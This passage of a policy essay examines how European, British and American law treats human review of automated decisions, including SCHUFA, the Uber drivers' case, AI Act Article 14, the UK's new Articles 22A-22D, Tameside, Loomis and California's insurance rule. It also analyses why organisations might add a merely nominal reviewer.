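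The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case the agency that produced the score has effectively made the decision, even if a lender's employee enters the refusal. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about courts, which gave Northpointe power by relying on its risk tool.

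The judgment leaves open how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants presumably meets that test, while one that refuses 60 may not, even though its staff could be following the score without thinking in those 60 cases. Frequent agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful loan officer will often agree with an accurate score.

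The European Commission wants to relax Article 22 through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Article 22 has not changed yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come.

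### Uber's fraud team

SCHUFA concerned a score that one firm sold to another. In a case about Uber, the same company ran the software and employed the people who were supposed to check it.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that staff investigated before closing an account. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its staff had, and the drivers had not had a proper chance to give their side.

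The drivers didn't have to prove they were innocent of fraud to win this point, which suggests the court was protecting a right and not just looking for errors. The court also expected Uber to produce evidence of real review, which matters because a driver who has lost his account cannot know what an employee in another country did with his file. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, adds that Uber owed its drivers meaningful human involvement even though it had built the system itself, because Article 22, unlike the AI Act, does not divide duties between developers and users.

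### The AI Act's approach

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in welfare, hiring and credit as high-risk. As *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises Article 14, overseers should understand a system's limits, be aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop the system.

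The stated aim of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is mostly error correction, though it also covers harms that a count of wrong decisions would miss. A claimant cannot use Article 14 to demand that somebody look at her case, and the overseer may monitor the system without ever opening her file. Elsewhere, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right doesn't include a power to change the decision.

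Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act, which is already law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), did not change Article 14's wording but postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, on developers' quality management.

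A system in use before the new dates is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency could therefore introduce a high-risk system in 2027 and run it for more than two years before Article 14 applied. During that time, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if the system made the decision alone or its output largely determined it.

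### Britain's new rules

The UK kept the European right after leaving the EU, and Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces its wording. Articles 22A to 22D replaced that right on 5 February 2026, but they do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

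Under the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may now make most significant decisions this way, but it must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The organisation then needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest and a decision that is either necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law.

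British law has therefore largely moved human review from the first decision to a later challenge, treating it as a right that people may choose to use. This has the same weakness as the earlier proposal to concentrate reviewers on appeals, because people who don't ask for review don't get it.

The word "meaningful" appears in the test for whether a decision is solely automated, but not in the safeguard that lets people obtain human intervention afterwards. An organisation could therefore argue that a brief second look is enough, although the separate right to contest the decision makes that argument harder. Ministers can add to the safeguards through regulations that Parliament must approve. They can also use regulations to declare that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use that power to rule out batch signatures, or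 to approve reviews that are only slightly more thorough.

When organisations assess whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, they must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a request for a Universal Credit advance is flagged, the official's involvement is probably meaningful if she checks the claimant's circumstances and often pays flagged requests. If she refuses because the score is high, the decision was reached mostly through profiling. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment in such cases, but they don't have to follow it.

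Draft guidance from the privacy regulator, the ICO, covers how to tell whether the new rules apply (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI and Shoosmiths' guidance for London councils, says that human review should be timely, competent and meaningful rather than token.

The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights has gone further, saying in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

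The committee's independence test would be hard to pass if courts applied it strictly. In the heart-sound experiment, even reviewers who gave their own answer first moved towards the failing AI's recommendations. The committee treats review mainly as part of a right to redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that people should know when AI is involved in decisions about them and have a remedy if something goes wrong. The committee's proposals are recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's response passed without any commitments.

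### The duty to inquire

British public bodies also have a much older duty, separate from data protection law, to inform themselves properly before making a decision. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected leaders wanted to drop. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

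The Tameside duty would require an official who adopts an AI recommendation to find out enough to make the decision properly. An official who refuses a claim because of a high fraud score, without knowing what the score measures or opening the claimant's documents, may have acted unlawfully even if the claimant is a fraudster. Review is a condition of lawful authority here because the decision's validity depends partly on the official's inquiry.

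The duty is not very demanding. Public bodies have wide discretion over how much to investigate, and courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. An official might satisfy the duty by relying on a well-tested model and checking one or two facts. The duty also doesn't settle whether a person has to make the decision. For many benefits, Parliament settled that in 1998 by allowing a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

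A human check on each case doesn't relieve an institution of its other duties. The 2020 *Bridges* case concerned police in South Wales who used facial recognition, with officers looking at each match before acting on it. The Court of Appeal held that these checks did not excuse the force from its duty to consider whether the software might be biased by race or sex, partly because people also make mistakes in identification. The duty concerned the system as a whole, so checking individual matches could not meet it.

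### Sentences, federal agencies and insurance claims

The best-known American ruling concerns COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him as high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was a trade secret. He also objected that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool used gender as a factor.

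In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a risk assessment score. It held that a judge may consider such a score but must not let it determine the sentence, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings, for example that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and that some studies have raised concerns about how they classify minority offenders.

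The ruling protects the defendant's right to an individual sentence by requiring that the judge make the decision. It treats human review as both a right and a condition of lawful authority, and adds warnings to reduce errors. Requiring independent reasons allows a higher court to check them, but the requirement is easy to meet because a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find something in the file that supports a long sentence. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. Even an honest judge may be wrong about that, because people are poor at knowing what influenced them.

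Abiri cites M-24-10, a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office instructing federal agencies, as an example of regulators writing conditions for legitimacy into rules. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, whose title includes "Public Trust". The new memorandum requires extra safeguards when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, train the people who oversee them and, where appropriate, give those affected timely human review and a chance to appeal.

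Testing and oversight help correct errors, while review and appeal look more like a right. That right is weak because a memorandum instructs agencies and generally gives a refused claimant nothing to enforce in court, and because an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements. The memorandum's title shows that the government considers public trust a goal worth naming, but not that human review produces trust.

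California has a firmer rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, software may help with the decision, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

Software can still approve care on its own, so legislators seem to have been worried about wrongful refusals. If they had valued human involvement for its own sake, they would have required it for approvals too. An insurer has no lawful authority to refuse care on these grounds without a clinician's decision, however accurate its software is. The rule sets no minimum time for that decision, so a regulator would have to work out whether a doctor who spent about a second signing a refusal could have considered the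 patient's history.

### How courts recognise real review

| Rule or ruling | Main purpose of review | Evidence that review is real |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | Right, close to a condition of authority | The score does not largely settle the outcome |
| Uber ruling | Right | Qualified staff; a chance for the driver to respond |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Error correction | Overseers understand the system and can override it |
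| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Right | Meaningful involvement, given the role of profiling |
| Tameside | Condition of authority | Reasonable steps to get the relevant information |
| *Loomis* | Right and condition of authority | Independent reasons for the sentence |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Error correction and right | Trained overseers; timely review and appeal |
| California insurance law | Error correction and condition of authority | A qualified clinician considers the patient's own case |

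Guidance endorsed by European privacy regulators in 2018 combines several of these tests. Under it, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A court can check most of this from records of staff qualifications, which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, and what reasons she gave. Records are easier to fake when software writes the reasons. An insurer could have a language model draft a paragraph about each patient's history for the doctor to sign, and the file would look better than one a busy doctor wrote herself. Logs of what the doctor opened before signing would then be more useful evidence than the paragraph.

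None of these tests depends on whether reviewers catch errors. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment were qualified and often overrode the AI, which would probably have satisfied a court, but the AI still made their diagnoses worse. Courts decide whether one person received a proper review, so they rarely see the other cases that would show how well the reviewers perform. A regulator could require organisations to test their reviewers on files with known errors and report the results.

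### Why an organisation might add a nominal reviewer

Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that in British law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something organisations must provide. Involving a reviewer before the decision can therefore remove the duty to offer one afterwards.

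Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applications a year. It could review each refusal carefully, openly automate the decisions while reviewing only the 5 percent that applicants challenge, or have an employee click through all of them.

| Approach | Reviews | Time for each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every refusal | 20,000 | 12 minutes | 4,000 |
| Open automation with review on request | 1,000 | 12 minutes | 200 |
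| Nominal approval | 20,000 | 5 seconds | 28 |

Nominal human approval is the cheapest option for the lender. If nobody examines the review closely, the lender also avoids having to tell applicants that software made the decision and let them contest it. Applicants would be better off if the lender admitted that it had automated the decision. If it doesn't, they can still complain that the review was a sham, as Uber's drivers did, but only if they suspect it.

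Organisations have more reason to fake human review when the law bans fully automated decisions, because a nominal reviewer can make an otherwise illegal system look lawful. Britain's new rules weaken this incentive by letting most organisations automate openly if they provide the required safeguards. The incentive remains strong where restrictions still apply, mainly to decisions based on sensitive data. People whose health records or ethnic origin affect a decision may therefore be the most likely to get a nominal reviewer.

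The European proposal to relax Article 22 could weaken the incentive in the same way. EDRi's fear that human intervention will become a formality is still reasonable, because a lender that automates openly must provide intervention on request and may do that badly too. But the applicant would know that software had made the decision and that she could challenge it.

A better solution is to base the duties on how much the software influences the decision, whether or not a person signs it. The SCHUFA judgment moves Article 22 in this direction. The "principal basis" test in M-25-21 is similar, and *Loomis* requires warnings even though a judge always passes the sentence. The AI Act generally classes systems as high-risk by their use. It exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile people, so having a person approve a fraud score would not exempt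 the scoring system.

A human reviewer's influence on a decision is harder to measure than their presence, and organisations would argue about it. A legislator could avoid many of those arguments by giving everyone who receives a significant refusal a right to reasons and a second look, whether a person or a machine made the first decision. The lender in the example would then save only 172 hours by choosing nominal approval over open automation, and would lose that saving too once it had to review the same challenges.

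### What law shows about legitimacy

These rules are fairly good evidence that legislators and judges want something besides accurate decisions, because none of them exempts an organisation whose software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Lawmakers might instead require a reviewer as a rough safeguard against error, since they can't easily verify that the software is more accurate. That probably explains much of Article 14 and California's rule. It is a less convincing explanation for the right to give one's side, which people have under Article 22 whether or not what they say changes the result.

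Courts give some weight to outcomes. In England, a judge must normally refuse a remedy for an unlawful decision if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the mistake. A claimant could show that an official never made proper inquiries and still receive no remedy because her claim would have failed anyway. Courts assess the official's conduct separately from the outcome, but often give the conduct less weight.

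Legal authority is also only part of normative legitimacy. If legality settled the matter, many unreviewed refusals in Britain would have gone from illegitimate to legitimate overnight when the law changed on 5 February 2026. Dutch courts long accepted the harsh childcare repayments, but that didn't make them fair. A ruling against an institution is more informative than one in its favour, because once a court finds that a democratic legislature never authorised a scheme such as Robodebt, good results or careful reviewers can't easily justify it.

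The law is even weaker evidence of perceived legitimacy. Few claimants have heard of Article 22C, and those who have may doubt that anyone will enforce it. Abiri claims that law cannot produce trust but can create conditions in which people may come to accept an institution's authority. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they accept a refusal, then comparing those whose letters explained the new right to human intervention with those whose letters mentioned it only in a link.
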